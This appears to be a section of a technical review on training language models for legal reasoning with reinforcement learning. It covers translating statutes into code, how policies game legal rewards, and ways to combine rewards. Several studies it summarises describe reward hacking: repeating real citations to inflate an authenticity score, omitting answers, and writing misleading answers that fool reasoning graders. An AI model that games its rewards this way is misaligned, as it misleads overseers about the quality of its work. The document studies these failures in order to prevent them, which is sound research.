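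### How well models translate law into code

The proposal treats translating law into code as feasible, partly because of a result from French law. Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025), in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, tested GPT-4.1 on 89 provisions, mostly about taxes and benefits, that lawyers and programmers had already translated into Catala. With 16 examples in the prompt, 88.8% of its translations had valid syntax, compared with 2.2% with no examples. The best fine-tuned models reached 93.3%.

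Valid syntax means only that the code follows Catala's grammar. GPT-4.1 scored 52.2 out of 100 on CodeBLEU, which measures similarity to the human translation. CodeBLEU is also a poor guide to meaning, since it penalises "on or before 30 April" when the reference has "before 1 May". Lorenzo and colleagues did not run the code on test cases, so the share of correct translations is unknown. Their examples of errors include an invented end date and a missing exception. The models also had help from human-written definitions of the legal concepts in the prompt.

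*Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) used models to translate American tax forms and their instructions into Lean, a language for programs and proofs. The system ran each program on sample tax returns, checked every box on the form against the correct value, and had the model rewrite the code for any box that was wrong. It then tested the finished program on new returns written by accountants.

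With GPT-6, the programs got every new return right for both 2024 and 2025. When GPT-6 filled in the 2025 returns without writing a program, it got 38% right, or 66% with web search. Other models did less well. For 2025, Claude Opus 5.5 got 85% right with this method and 95% with an ordinary debugging loop, while a small Qwen model got none right with either.

This is strong evidence that the best models can translate detailed instructions. But tax forms are much easier to translate than statutes, because officials have already worked out the calculation and explained it to ordinary taxpayers. The returns used for repair ran only 44% of the branches in the code, and the final test ran about 73%, so a perfect score leaves some rules untested.

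To look for hidden errors, Han and colleagues compared 50 boxes in Claude Opus 5.5's code with a reference program. They proved that 43 matched the reference for every input. The model had made errors in six of the other seven. In the seventh, the error was in the reference, which gave some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of $200,000. A reward based on that reference would have penalised the model's correct code.

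Equivalence would still be a much better reward than valid syntax. *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025) describes training a model on about 5,800 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 if its formal statement was equivalent to a reference and 0 otherwise. The French dataset has only 591 provisions, so a legal version would first need experts to translate many more.

Tests also need to come from someone other than the person who wrote the reference. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, wrote a program to decide whether Korean companies counted as small or medium-sized, and compared its results with 10,901 annual disclosures by the companies. At first, the program agreed with 83–86% of the disclosures. Adding one transitional provision, which let some firms keep their old status until March 2018, raised agreement to 89–90%. A translation of only the main text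 of the law would miss that provision.

When language models wrote the rules, giving them the right provisions helped less when Bae graded the results against companies' disclosures than when Bae graded them against Bae's own program. The difference comes partly from how the comparison works, and companies can misreport their status. Still, the difference suggests that a policy can score well by adopting the grader's reading of the law.

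### A training run on executable rules

One team has trained a model on the results of running legal code, though without Catala or a verification kernel. Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026), in *DeonticBench*, collected 6,232 questions about US taxes, housing, immigration appeals and airline baggage fees. For each question, the policy had to write the relevant rules and facts in Prolog, a language in which a program states facts and rules and the computer derives the answer. The reward was

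- 1 if the program ran and printed the right answer
- up to 0.2 if the program failed to run, depending on how many of its named relations matched those in a reference program
- 0 if the program ran and printed a wrong answer

The second line was meant to guide a policy that couldn't yet write working code. But it also rewards a broken program with the right vocabulary more than a working program with one wrong number. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, a group of five contains no right answer 77% of the time, and then only the broken programs earn a reward. The researchers used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which at least keeps the push towards broken programs small.

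The reward for a right answer is also flawed because it depends only on what the program prints. Half of the immigration appeals in the collection succeeded and half failed, so a one-line program that prints "Dismissed" would earn the full reward on about half of them without containing any immigration law. The changed-fact test that Kang and colleagues used for JPO would detect such a program.

The table gives scores for the policy, Qwen2.5-32B, on difficult questions held out from training, with example programs in the prompt. The first two rows show accuracy in per cent, and the others show an F1 score out of 100, averaged over the two possible answers. In the last column, the model had preference training before reinforcement learning.

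| Task | Untrained | Imitation | Imitation and GRPO | Imitation, preferences and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculations | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| Baggage fees | 15.9 | 53.5 | 55.2 | 60.4 |
| True-or-false tax claims | 29.1 | 41.6 | 44.0 | 54.0 |
| Immigration appeals | 10.3 | 35.0 | 40.8 | 46.4 |
| Housing law | 35.1 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 43.0 |

Imitation produced most of the improvement. The further gains from reinforcement learning are within the margins of error, which are 10 to 20 points either way on every task except the tax calculations. Tax calculations should suit a formal checker best, but every version of the policy got fewer than 10% of them right.

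A stronger policy would probably have learned more, since it would have produced more correct answers to reinforce. In *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) later raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on the difficult tax calculations from 30% to 60% without further training by letting it search the statute with software tools. The same tools lowered the accuracy of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B, from 34% to 11%.

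Dou and colleagues examined the difficult questions that three leading models failed on every attempt. In the tax calculations, the most common fault was entering the wrong facts, such as a person's filing status. In housing law, over 90% of the failures came from applying the wrong rule. Better code would not fix these errors, because a Prolog program that runs correctly can still give a wrong answer if it starts from the wrong facts or the wrong rule.

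### Letting lawyers write the rules

A safer arrangement is for experts to translate the statute once and for the policy to supply only the inputs. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) reports strong results on tax questions with a hand-translated statute, though it also found that the largest models were beginning to manage without one. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) divides the work the same way for a rule of Dutch insolvency law, using a handwritten Catala program and a language model that decides from past judgments how the rule's open-textured terms apply.

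For the deposit case, lawyers would write sections 12 and 13 as code, so the policy could no longer gain reward from a trivial or overly narrow version of the statute. The policy would enter the dates, the amount and its view on the excuse, with reasons for that view. The reward function could check the dates against the file, while a model grader or a lawyer scored the reasons.

This arrangement would also catch the faulty syllogism that most of the structural rewards missed, in which the landlord was in hospital, paid late and therefore owed double. *Know Your Limits* (2026) reports that language models often accept a legal conclusion that depends on an unstated assumption, while a formal solver more often finds that the information is insufficient. The solver could not derive the double debt without a value for whether the landlord had an excuse. The policy could still enter "no excuse"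 without giving a good reason, but the assumption would be visible to the grader.

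## How models have gamed legal rewards

Every reward described so far measures something slightly different from good legal work, and training can widen the difference through reward hacking. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a model grader's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

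The bias term covers anything unrelated to quality that raises the score, such as length or a confident tone. By their definition, a policy is hacking the reward if average bias grows during training while average quality stays level or falls. The trainer sees only the sum of quality and bias, and so can't tell from a rising score which one is growing.

### A score that rises while quality falls

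In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this problem by using a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then trained policies on the smaller models' scores. During policy training, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score, which represented true quality, rose at first and later fell. The experiments used GPT-3 models, which are now very old.

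Gao and colleagues call this over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines the term more narrowly, as the stage at which true quality falls as the training score rises.

For reinforcement learning, the true score followed the curve

true score = d × (α − β × ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β depend on the reward model. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.5 for β, the true score peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7. It is back at zero, its starting value, when d is about 7.4. A trainer who watched only the training score would see no reason to stop at 2.7.

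Larger reward models and more comparison data improved the true score, but penalising drift from the starting model did not. At any given distance from that model, the true score was about the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their settings.

The fall suggests that errors in the reward favour particular kinds of answer, which a policy can learn to write. Simple random error would not produce it. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, an answer that scores two points above average is, on average, one point better than average, so quality keeps rising with the score.

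### Rewarding the look of legal writing

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk built a legal reward entirely from surface features:

1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal jargon + 0.3 × length

The reward measured each feature in standard deviations from the untrained model's average, capped at three in either direction. Sahoo and Shenk also recorded whether each answer was correct, but gave correctness no weight in the reward.

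Qwen3-8B was trained with GRPO on 476 yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a collection of mostly American legal reasoning tests. The questions came from 16 tasks on subjects such as hearsay, court jurisdiction and consumer contracts. The prompt told the model to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". The table shows results on 320 other questions from the same tasks.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
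|---|---|---|
| Right answers, as a share of all questions | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| Answers in the required format | 0.900 | 0.109 |
| Right answers, as a share of those in the required format | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Jargon terms per answer | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per answer | 107 | 193 |

Accuracy fell on all 16 tasks and reached zero on nine. Overall, it fell from 0.500 to 0.072, entirely because the share of responses with the required answer line fell from 0.900 to 0.109. Among responses that had the line, accuracy rose from 0.556 to 0.657. It is unclear whether the model became better or worse at law, because only about 35 responses had the line after training, and their accuracy could plausibly be anything from 0.49 to 0.79. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy among responses with the line fell from 0.542 to 0.200, but the second figure comes from only five responses.

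One printed example concerns a contract clause on severability, the rule that the rest of a contract survives if one provision is invalid. Before training, the model responded only "Answer: Yes", which was correct. After training, it wrote 203 words about the clause without answering the question. This longer response contained no citations or jargon, so it earned points only for its length.

### Declining to answer or running out of room

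The experiment limited each answer to 256 tokens, roughly 190 words of this kind of text, but the length reward kept growing up to about 308 words. Answers averaged 136 tokens near the start of training, 250 over the second half, and exactly 256 at the end. Because the prompt put the answer line last, a response that ran to the limit was cut off before reaching it.

The policy may therefore have learned not to commit itself, or to write at length until the limit cut it off. The reward caused the failure in either case, but Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't tell which explanation is right. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would help, but they have not done so. The cut-off is the simpler explanation, because the reward contained no penalty for answering and most responses ended at or near the limit. The experiment doesn't establish the "strategic abstention" described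 in the paper's subtitle.

Sahoo and Shenk also offer a proof that never giving an answer is the best policy under such a reward. They assume that a model can write equally long text, with as many citations and as much jargon, whether or not it includes an answer line. A policy that never answers then scores at least as well as any policy whose text has the same features. But a policy that always answers at the end of equally long text scores just as well. Not answering scores strictly higher only where the proof compares long responses without an answer to short ones with one, and that difference comes from length. The proof therefore shows that the reward provides no incentive to answer, but not that it favours leaving the answer out.

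The token limit slightly penalises answering, because the policy has to stop early enough to fit in the last line. One standard deviation of length was about 67 words, so finishing 20 words early would reduce the score by 0.3 × 20/67, or about 0.09 points.

### How much weight correctness needs

One proposed remedy is a correctness term worth 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, multiplied by a weight w. The bare response "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1 on the original reward, because it has no citations, no jargon and very few words. Over the second half of training, the policy's responses averaged about 1.0. A short right answer therefore beats a typical long response without an answer only if

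−1.1 + w > 1.0

which means that w must be above about 2.

That weight is enough only if the model is certain to be right. The untrained model was right in 55.6% of the answers it gave in the required format. At that rate, the average value of answering is 0.556 − 0.444 = 0.112, and the weight would have to be about 19 before short answers scored better. The long responses' score also kept rising, reaching about 1.7 by the end of training. At that score, the weight would have to be 2.8 even if the model were certain to be right.

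The policy's third option is to write a long response and leave room for the answer. This loses only the 0.09 points for finishing early, and even at 55.6% accuracy, a weight of about 0.8 would make up for that loss. So although a two-word answer needs a weight above 2 to be competitive, a smaller weight might be enough to get the policy to write the answer line again.

Sahoo and Shenk also suggest several easier changes. Asking for the answer first would keep the length limit from cutting it off, though the policy could still fill the remaining space with padding. Capping the length reward below the limit would remove the incentive to reach it. Penalising a missing answer would also bring back the answer line, but on a yes-or-no question the policy could avoid the penalty by guessing instead of reasoning about the law.

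The drift penalty gave almost no protection. On the set of 84 questions, accuracy fell from 0.500 at step 15 to 0.333 at step 45, less than a tenth of the way through training. The KL divergence at step 45 was about 0.007 and its weight was 0.02, so the penalty was about 0.00014 points.

The experiment used one model, one set of weights and one random seed. Its reward also ignored correctness, which no sensible trainer would do. But other legal rewards have similar components. LexPam's reward for legal calculations counts keywords, and JPO's reward for criminal judgments gives points for the length of each stage. Both also reward the right outcome, which makes a collapse like this one much less likely.

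### Repeating real citations

Hu and colleagues tested a more realistic reward in their 2026 study. They started from a version of Qwen3-8B that they had fine-tuned on Chinese legal cases, and trained it with GRPO. The main rewards, which stayed on throughout, measured performance on the legal tasks themselves. The researchers added one more reward, based on their database check of the statute citations in the reasoning:

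reward = citations that match a real statute / all statute citations

Every mention of a statute counted separately, and this turned out to be the weakness.

| Measure | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity reward | 0.542 | 0.934 |
| Statute citations per answer | 3.18 | 12.46 |
| Mentions of each correct and relevant statute | 1.21 | 4.87 |
| Score for applying the right statutes | 0.667 | 0.669 |

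By the authenticity reward, the model had improved enormously. Its score for applying the right statutes had barely moved.

Suppose an answer in the deposit case cites two real sections, 12 and 13, and one that doesn't exist, 13A. It scores 2/3, or 0.67. If the answer mentions section 12 another nine times, its score rises to 11/12, or 0.92, even though it still cites the nonexistent section and tells the tenant nothing new.

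Deleting the citation to section 13A would raise the score to 1, which is more than any amount of repetition can achieve. But the policy would have to identify that citation as false, whereas repetition requires only one section that it can identify as real. An answer without a false citation already scores 1, so the reward encourages padding only in answers that contain one.

The averages give a rough idea of how much of the gain came from padding. An answer contained about 3.18 × 0.458 = 1.5 false citations before GRPO and about 12.46 × 0.066 = 0.8 afterwards. These are estimates, because the average of the false shares in individual answers is not the same as the overall share. If the number of false citations had stayed at 1.5, the extra citations alone would have raised the reward to about 0.88. Padding thus explains most of the rise, but the policy may also have invented somewhat fewer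 statutes.

The main rewards didn't prevent this because repetition didn't affect them. The score for applying the right statutes, for instance, compares the set of statutes in the answer with the expected set, so repeats don't count. These rewards probably kept the legal score from falling, whereas accuracy collapsed in the experiment by Sahoo and Shenk, which gave correctness no weight. Here the policy gamed a part of the reward that had no bearing on its legal performance. This isn't over-optimisation under the narrow definition, since the legal score didn't drop. But an answer with twelve citations where three would do is harder to read, and none of the reported measures captured that.

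### Closing one gap and opening another

The repetition would stop if the reward counted each distinct statute once, or if it subtracted a fixed amount for each false citation, whatever else the answer cites. The table applies both changes to the deposit case, with a penalty of 0.5 for each false citation. The last column combines that penalty with citation F1, using sections 12 and 13 as the expected authorities and counting each section once.

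| Citations in the answer | Share of all mentions | Share of distinct statutes | Charge only | F1 minus the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 13 and the false 13A | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.50 | 0.30 |
| The same, with 12 repeated nine times | 0.92 | 0.67 | −0.50 | 0.30 |
| The same as the first row, plus nine irrelevant real sections | 0.92 | 0.92 | −0.50 | −0.21 |
| 12 only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
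| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 12 and 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Counting distinct statutes removes the benefit of repeating section 12, but citing nine different irrelevant sections reduces the share of false citations just as much. A policy could learn to cite the definitions, the commencement date and anything else it can reproduce reliably. It could also cite subsections of one section separately if the program counted them as distinct statutes.

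With the fixed penalty, no number of real citations can offset a false one. But an answer with no citations scores as well as a perfect one, so citing nothing is safest. A policy could also write "tenancy law requires" instead of naming a section, which would leave a program that extracts citations with nothing to check.

Only the reward in the last column scores the correct answer highest. It needs a list of expected authorities, which is hard to compile for case law. It also doesn't check the answer's descriptions of sections 12 and 13, so a model could still score well by citing a real, relevant section and describing it falsely. An entailment check can catch false descriptions, but it is subject to the errors described earlier.

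### How policies exploit model graders

A model grader reads the whole answer, so it is harder to game with bare repetition. Policies still exploit model graders, though most of the evidence for this comes from outside law, in medicine, science, mathematics and general writing.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates grader mistakes from gaps in the rubric. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models checked the grading. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected.

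With the weak grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upwards. The stronger grader therefore helped a great deal, but a sizeable part of the policy's gains was still undeserved.

The graders' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size, and all three are easy to imagine in law:

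- The grader accepts part of a criterion. A rubric might require the answer to state that section 13 doubles the debt and that there is an exception, and the grader gives credit for the doubling alone.
- The grader treats something as stated when the answer only hints at it, such as a reason for rejecting the landlord's excuse.
- The grader accepts a related idea in place of the right one. Graders of Korean judgments did this when they accepted possession of a house for ownership.

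The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, in nearly the same proportions.

Gaps in the rubric caused problems even when the grading was good. In medicine, the panel compared answers from the policy trained with the stronger grader to answers from the untrained model. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. On seven-point scales, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 points lower for accuracy and 2.91 points lower for conciseness.

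A likely reason is that about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that requires an answer to recommend consulting a healthcare provider, which a stock sentence satisfies. A legal rubric that gave points for "recommends consulting a lawyer" would have the same defect.

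Mahmoud and colleagues ran each kind of training once, and their panel consisted of models, which may miss the same problems as the training graders. The link between the rubric's balance and the drop in quality is also only a correlation.

### Which weaknesses a policy finds first

Some flaws in a grader are easier to exploit than others. Wang and colleagues studied this by adding a bonus to a grader's score for one known feature at a time, such as particular words or self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B in eight such settings, and it exploited the bonus in six. The exploitation began after roughly 70 to 120 steps when good answers had the feature about as often as poor ones early in training, and after more than 450 steps when good answers had it much less often.

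The pattern matters for law because good legal writing is often thorough, formal in vocabulary and supported by citations. If a grader overvalues these features, training reinforces them along with real improvements, and the policy will probably start exaggerating them early.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, give a rule for predicting which weakness a policy will exploit first. They multiply how often the policy already produces a flawed pattern by how often the grader accepts it. Suppose 4% of a policy's answers reject the landlord's excuse without giving a reason, and the grader accepts half of them. Another 0.5% cite an invented case, and the grader accepts 90% of those. The products are 2% and 0.45%, so the rule predicts that missing reasons will spread first, even though the grader is worse at spotting invented cases.

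The researchers tested the rule on small models solving mathematics problems, after deliberately teaching them the flawed patterns. Exploitation occurred in 12 runs of the main experiment, and the pattern with the highest product came first in all 12. The grader's error rate alone was enough to identify the pattern that came first in only six of those runs.

Exploitation also occurred only on hard questions, and the way GRPO calculates advantages may explain this. If only one answer in a group of eight gets a point, its advantage is about 2.65, but if six get a point, each of the six has an advantage of about 0.58. On a hard question, an answer that fools the grader may be the only one rewarded, so training reinforces it strongly. Several legal experiments have trained small policies on questions they usually got wrong, where a grader's weaknesses would be most dangerous.

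### Whether stronger graders solve the problem

A natural response is to use a grader that reasons before it gives a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, with a design like the one from 2022. They used a large model as the gold standard and trained smaller graders to reproduce its scores. Graders that scored without reasoning produced the familiar pattern, in which the training score rose and the gold-standard score eventually fell.

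Graders that reasoned first seemed to do much better, because the policies trained with them also scored highly with the gold-standard grader. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that the policies had learned to get high scores from that grader too, with misleading answers that did not do what the user had asked. These answers also did well on a public benchmark with a different grader. High scores from an independent grader therefore do not prove that a policy has improved, so someone has to read the answers.

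*RLSR* (2025) reports a more hopeful result, in which policies quickly learned to fool small graders but GPT-4o resisted them. That experiment involved formal reasoning, where a grader can check the calculation. Legal interpretation offers fewer such checks. Much stronger graders are also available now, so neither study establishes how well the best current ones would resist being fooled.

### What this means for legal graders

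*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct legal evidence. It tested reward models, without training a policy, on 784 pairs of answers to questions on law, policy and compliance, prepared with two New York attorneys. A language model produced the worse answer in each pair by rewriting the good one to introduce a single fault while keeping its length, structure and tone. Law students then reviewed the pairs. A reward model passed if it scored the good answer higher, so guessing would be right half the time.

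| Fault in the rewritten answer | Good answer preferred, range across eight reward models |
|---|---|
| Fake or unsupported authority | 55–90% |
| A required element of the reasoning left out | 46–79% |
| Appropriate caveats removed | 21–77% |

The last two rows rest on about 70 test pairs each, so any single figure could be off by around ten points. On fake authority, the two weakest models did only slightly better than guessing. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, had a lower overall score than two much smaller ones. A model from the Skywork family did well at choosing legal answers in the LexReward experiment, but the three Skywork models among these eight scored the good answer higher than the one with fake authority 57% to 78% of the time. A reward model can therefore be useful for choosing among ordinary answers and still be easy to exploit.

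The legal runs described earlier don't show whether models would learn to exploit these faults in training. Their rubrics, like the medical ones, seem to consist largely of things an answer should include. But Harvey's Tenet run included a small preference for shorter documents, and the Korean policy trained on LEGIT covered fewer issues after training, so legal policies don't always pad their answers. Some of the runs may also have been too short to show the problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that hacking sets in late in training, while Harvey's run on a small Qwen model lasted only 40 steps. Steps differ in size between experiments, so this comparison is loose.

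Law has an advantage over most fields that rely on graders, because a program can check some of the criteria that graders judge badly, such as whether a case exists or a quotation is accurate. Caveats are harder to protect. In the deposit case, one answer might say that the hospital stay was no excuse, and another that it was probably no excuse, though no decision settles the point. The worst reward model in the test preferred the version without caveats nearly four times in five. If that preference is repeated over enough questions, GRPO will train a model to leave out caveats.

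## Combining the rewards, monitoring training and testing the result

Catching most of the faults described so far requires several rewards, such as a database lookup for citations, an entailment check for claims and a rubric for the reasoning. Standard GRPO needs a single number for each answer, so the trainer has to combine them. Before training starts, the trainer should also set aside a development set of cases to guide decisions during training and a test set that stays unopened until the end. The policy never trains on either set.

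### Adding the scores together

Most of the legal rewards described earlier are weighted sums, in which a high score on one part can offset a low score on another. Suppose a trainer adds a citation score (the share of cited sections that exist) to a style score from a model grader. In the deposit case, a plain answer that cites sections 12 and 13 scores 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. A polished answer that also cites the invented section 13A scores 0.67 + 0.9 = 1.57, so training favours the answer with the false citation.

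Halving the weight on style would fix the ranking of this pair, since the scores would become 1.2 and 1.12. It would not help with a group in which every answer cites section 13A, because the citation scores would be equal and style alone would decide which answer training reinforces. The last column of the table uses a gate, which sets an answer's reward to zero if any of its citations is false.

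| Answer, all citing 13A | Style score | Sum | Sum with style weighted at 0.1 | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1.57 | 0.76 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.73 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.73 | 0 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0 |
| GRPO advantage of A | | +1.41 | +1.41 | 0 |

Cutting the weight to 0.1 shrinks the differences between the scores. GRPO divides those differences by the standard deviation, which shrinks by the same proportion, so Answer A's advantage stays the same.

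*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect and shows how much damage it can do. The researchers trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B.

| Reward | Problems solved in at least one of four tries | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 7.6% | 497 |
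| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Equal sum of correctness and brevity | 22.0% | 9 |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity | 21.3% | 9 |
| Credit only for answers that are both correct and short | 21.9% | 9 |
| Gate: brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 58.1% | 175 |

With either sum, the policy stopped working through the problems and wrote only a guess. In another experiment, a deliberate flaw in the grading rewarded negative numbers. A small weight on the second reward protected Qwen3-4B there, but the same weight failed with a smaller model. A trainer therefore can't rely on a weight that worked for someone else.

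Rewarding only solutions that were both correct and short also failed, probably because correct but long solutions earned nothing. Short guesses that happened to be right were then the easiest way to earn a reward. A legal version that rewarded only short, correct verdicts would have the same problem, especially on yes-or-no questions.

*GDEPO* (2026) shows that summing rewards can penalise a correct answer by giving it a negative advantage if its other scores are low enough.

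### Putting the important checks first

The gate that Li and colleagues used has the formula

reward = main × (1 + λ₁ × other₁ + λ₂ × other₂ + …) / (1 + λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

Here "main" is 1 or 0, and each λ is the weight on one of the other rewards. With one other reward and λ = 1, a correct long answer earns 0.5, a correct short one earns 1, and a wrong answer of any length earns 0.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, also found that making a reward conditional on correctness worked better than reducing its weight. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics with a bonus for staying under 4,000 tokens. Cutting the bonus's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit. Giving the bonus only for correct answers raised GRPO's accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics contest, from 50.2% to 53.3%, but the share of answers over the limit rose from 2.1% to 29.2%.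 *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training an AI agent, reports that reward hacking stopped once the rewards for behaviour depended on correctness.

Liu, Dong and colleagues propose a further change called GDPO, which standardises each reward separately before adding them. Suppose two answers are judged on two yes-or-no rewards. GRPO gives the better answer the same advantage whether it scores higher on one reward or both, while GDPO gives it twice the advantage for scoring higher on both. This preserves more information, but it doesn't indicate which reward matters more. When Li and colleagues tried a similar method on their brevity task, Qwen3-4B again collapsed to nine-token guesses.

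The benefit of separate standardisation may also depend on the task. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) compared three methods on rewards for accuracy, format, length and structure. Its own method earned the highest reward during training, followed by GDPO and then GRPO. On new questions, however, GRPO and GDPO both scored about 0.52 for accuracy, while the new method scored 0.49.

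In law, the hard part is choosing what the gate should test. It can test correctness when the question is about a deadline or a tax bill. For the hospital excuse, the only available label may be one court's decision, and a gate based on that label would give no reward to a good argument for the other side. Testing for false citations is better because a database check can detect many of them and they are wrong under any legal theory. But an answer with no citations would pass that gate, so answers that pass must earn their points on a measure that gives nothing to an empty answer, such as citation F1 or coverage of the necessary issues.

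A veto is a gate that acts only when a program detects a particular fault. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the whole reward by zero if an answer fails any of its criteria against gaming. This works as long as rewards can't be negative. If an answer loses 4 points for each unsupported claim, its reward might be −3, and inventing a case would then trigger the veto and raise the reward to 0.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) avoids this with a veto that cancels a positive score when it detects a known exploit but leaves a score of zero or below unchanged. The veto gives no reward for avoiding the exploit. Training on legal text should do the same, because a bonus for having no false citations would reward an answer that cites nothing.

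A softer alternative suits a main reward with many possible values. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) combines the advantages so that a secondary reward can't lift an answer that scores poorly on the main reward above one that scores well on it.

### When every answer fails the gate

In the table of four answers that all cite section 13A, the gate gives every answer 0, so the policy learns nothing from the question. This is still better than reinforcing the most polished false citation.

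The waste can be considerable. Before reinforcement learning, the model that Hu and colleagues trained on Chinese law cited about 3.2 statutes per answer, and about 54% of its citations passed the database check. If errors were independent, about 14% of its answers would have no false citation, and in 29% of groups of eight, every answer would have at least one. Errors probably cluster in particular answers and questions, so the true figures could be quite different.

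*What Broke & Why* warns that a gate helps only if a meaningful share of answers passes it. It suggests starting with supervised fine-tuning, giving partial credit, or beginning with easier tasks. For legal text, the easier tasks could be prompts that include the relevant statutes, with the statutes removed later in training. For partial credit, the reward could subtract a fixed amount for each distinct false citation, so that an answer with one scores higher than an answer with three. Partial credit would still reinforce some answers that contain a false citation, so the trainer should switch to the strict gate once enough answers pass it.

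### Using one extra reward at a time

Hu and colleagues took another approach in their 2026 study. They divided the rewards into primary ones, which measure performance on the legal tasks themselves, and six auxiliary ones. The auxiliary rewards covered the layout of the answer, its data format, the form of its citations, its style, whether its statutes were real, and whether those statutes supported the conclusion. Training followed these steps:

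1. Keep the primary rewards on throughout.
2. Switch on one auxiliary reward.
3. After every 100 training steps, score the model on the development set. Save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model and the state of the training program, whenever the score equals or beats the best so far.
4. From the fourth check onwards, compare the best score so far with the best score four checks earlier. If it has risen by less than 0.0005, retire the auxiliary reward.
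5. Return to the best checkpoint from that reward's period, discard the later steps, and switch on the next auxiliary reward.
6. After retiring all six, continue with the primary rewards alone until the same test detects a stall or the total reaches 3,000 steps, not counting discarded ones.

The table shows the effect on a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B model, measured on a benchmark of 3,462 Chinese cases. Scores run from 0 to 1.

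| Reinforcement learning | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7667 | |
| Primary rewards only | 0.7684 | +0.0017 |
| Primary rewards and all six others throughout | 0.7671 | +0.0004 |
| One auxiliary reward at a time, without returning to the best checkpoint | 0.7718 | +0.0051 |
| Full method | 0.7786 | +0.0119 |

Keeping every reward on worked slightly worse than using the primary rewards alone, much as combining two answer rewards worked worse than using either alone in the Thai study. All these gains are small. The full method added 1.2 points out of 100, less than half of the 2.7 points that Hu and colleagues had already gained by changing how fine-tuning weighted the reasoning and the final answer.

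The table has one score for each method and no estimate of random variation. Another experiment gives a rough idea of that variation. They ran the full method on the original Qwen3-8B, without fine-tuning, using five different orders for the auxiliary rewards, and the scores ranged from 0.6671 to 0.6735, a spread of 0.0064. Differences of 0.0017 and 0.0004 therefore mean very little. The full method's lead of 0.0102 over the primary rewards alone is more convincing, but confirming it would take repeated runs.

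Part of that lead may also come from keeping the best checkpoint. A fairer test would have let the run with primary rewards alone keep its best checkpoint too. On two other benchmarks, the full method improved on fine-tuning by 3.0 and 4.9 points. Those comparisons don't include a run with primary rewards alone, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the schedule.

The method also relies heavily on one development set, which it may use up to 55 times. If the scores of 55 equally good checkpoints differed only by random error, the highest would still be about 2.3 standard deviations above the average. Hu and colleagues took their final scores from separate test cases, so this effect doesn't inflate the 0.7786, but chance can still affect which checkpoint and which rewards the method keeps.

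For example, suppose the first auxiliary reward has no effect. By the fourth check there are five scores, including the starting score, which is the highest only a fifth of the time. If the random error is much larger than 0.0005, the useless reward will pass its first review nearly 80% of the time. A trainer can reduce this risk by scoring the same checkpoint several times to measure the error and setting the threshold above it. Using one half of the development set to retire rewards and the other half to choose checkpoints would also help.

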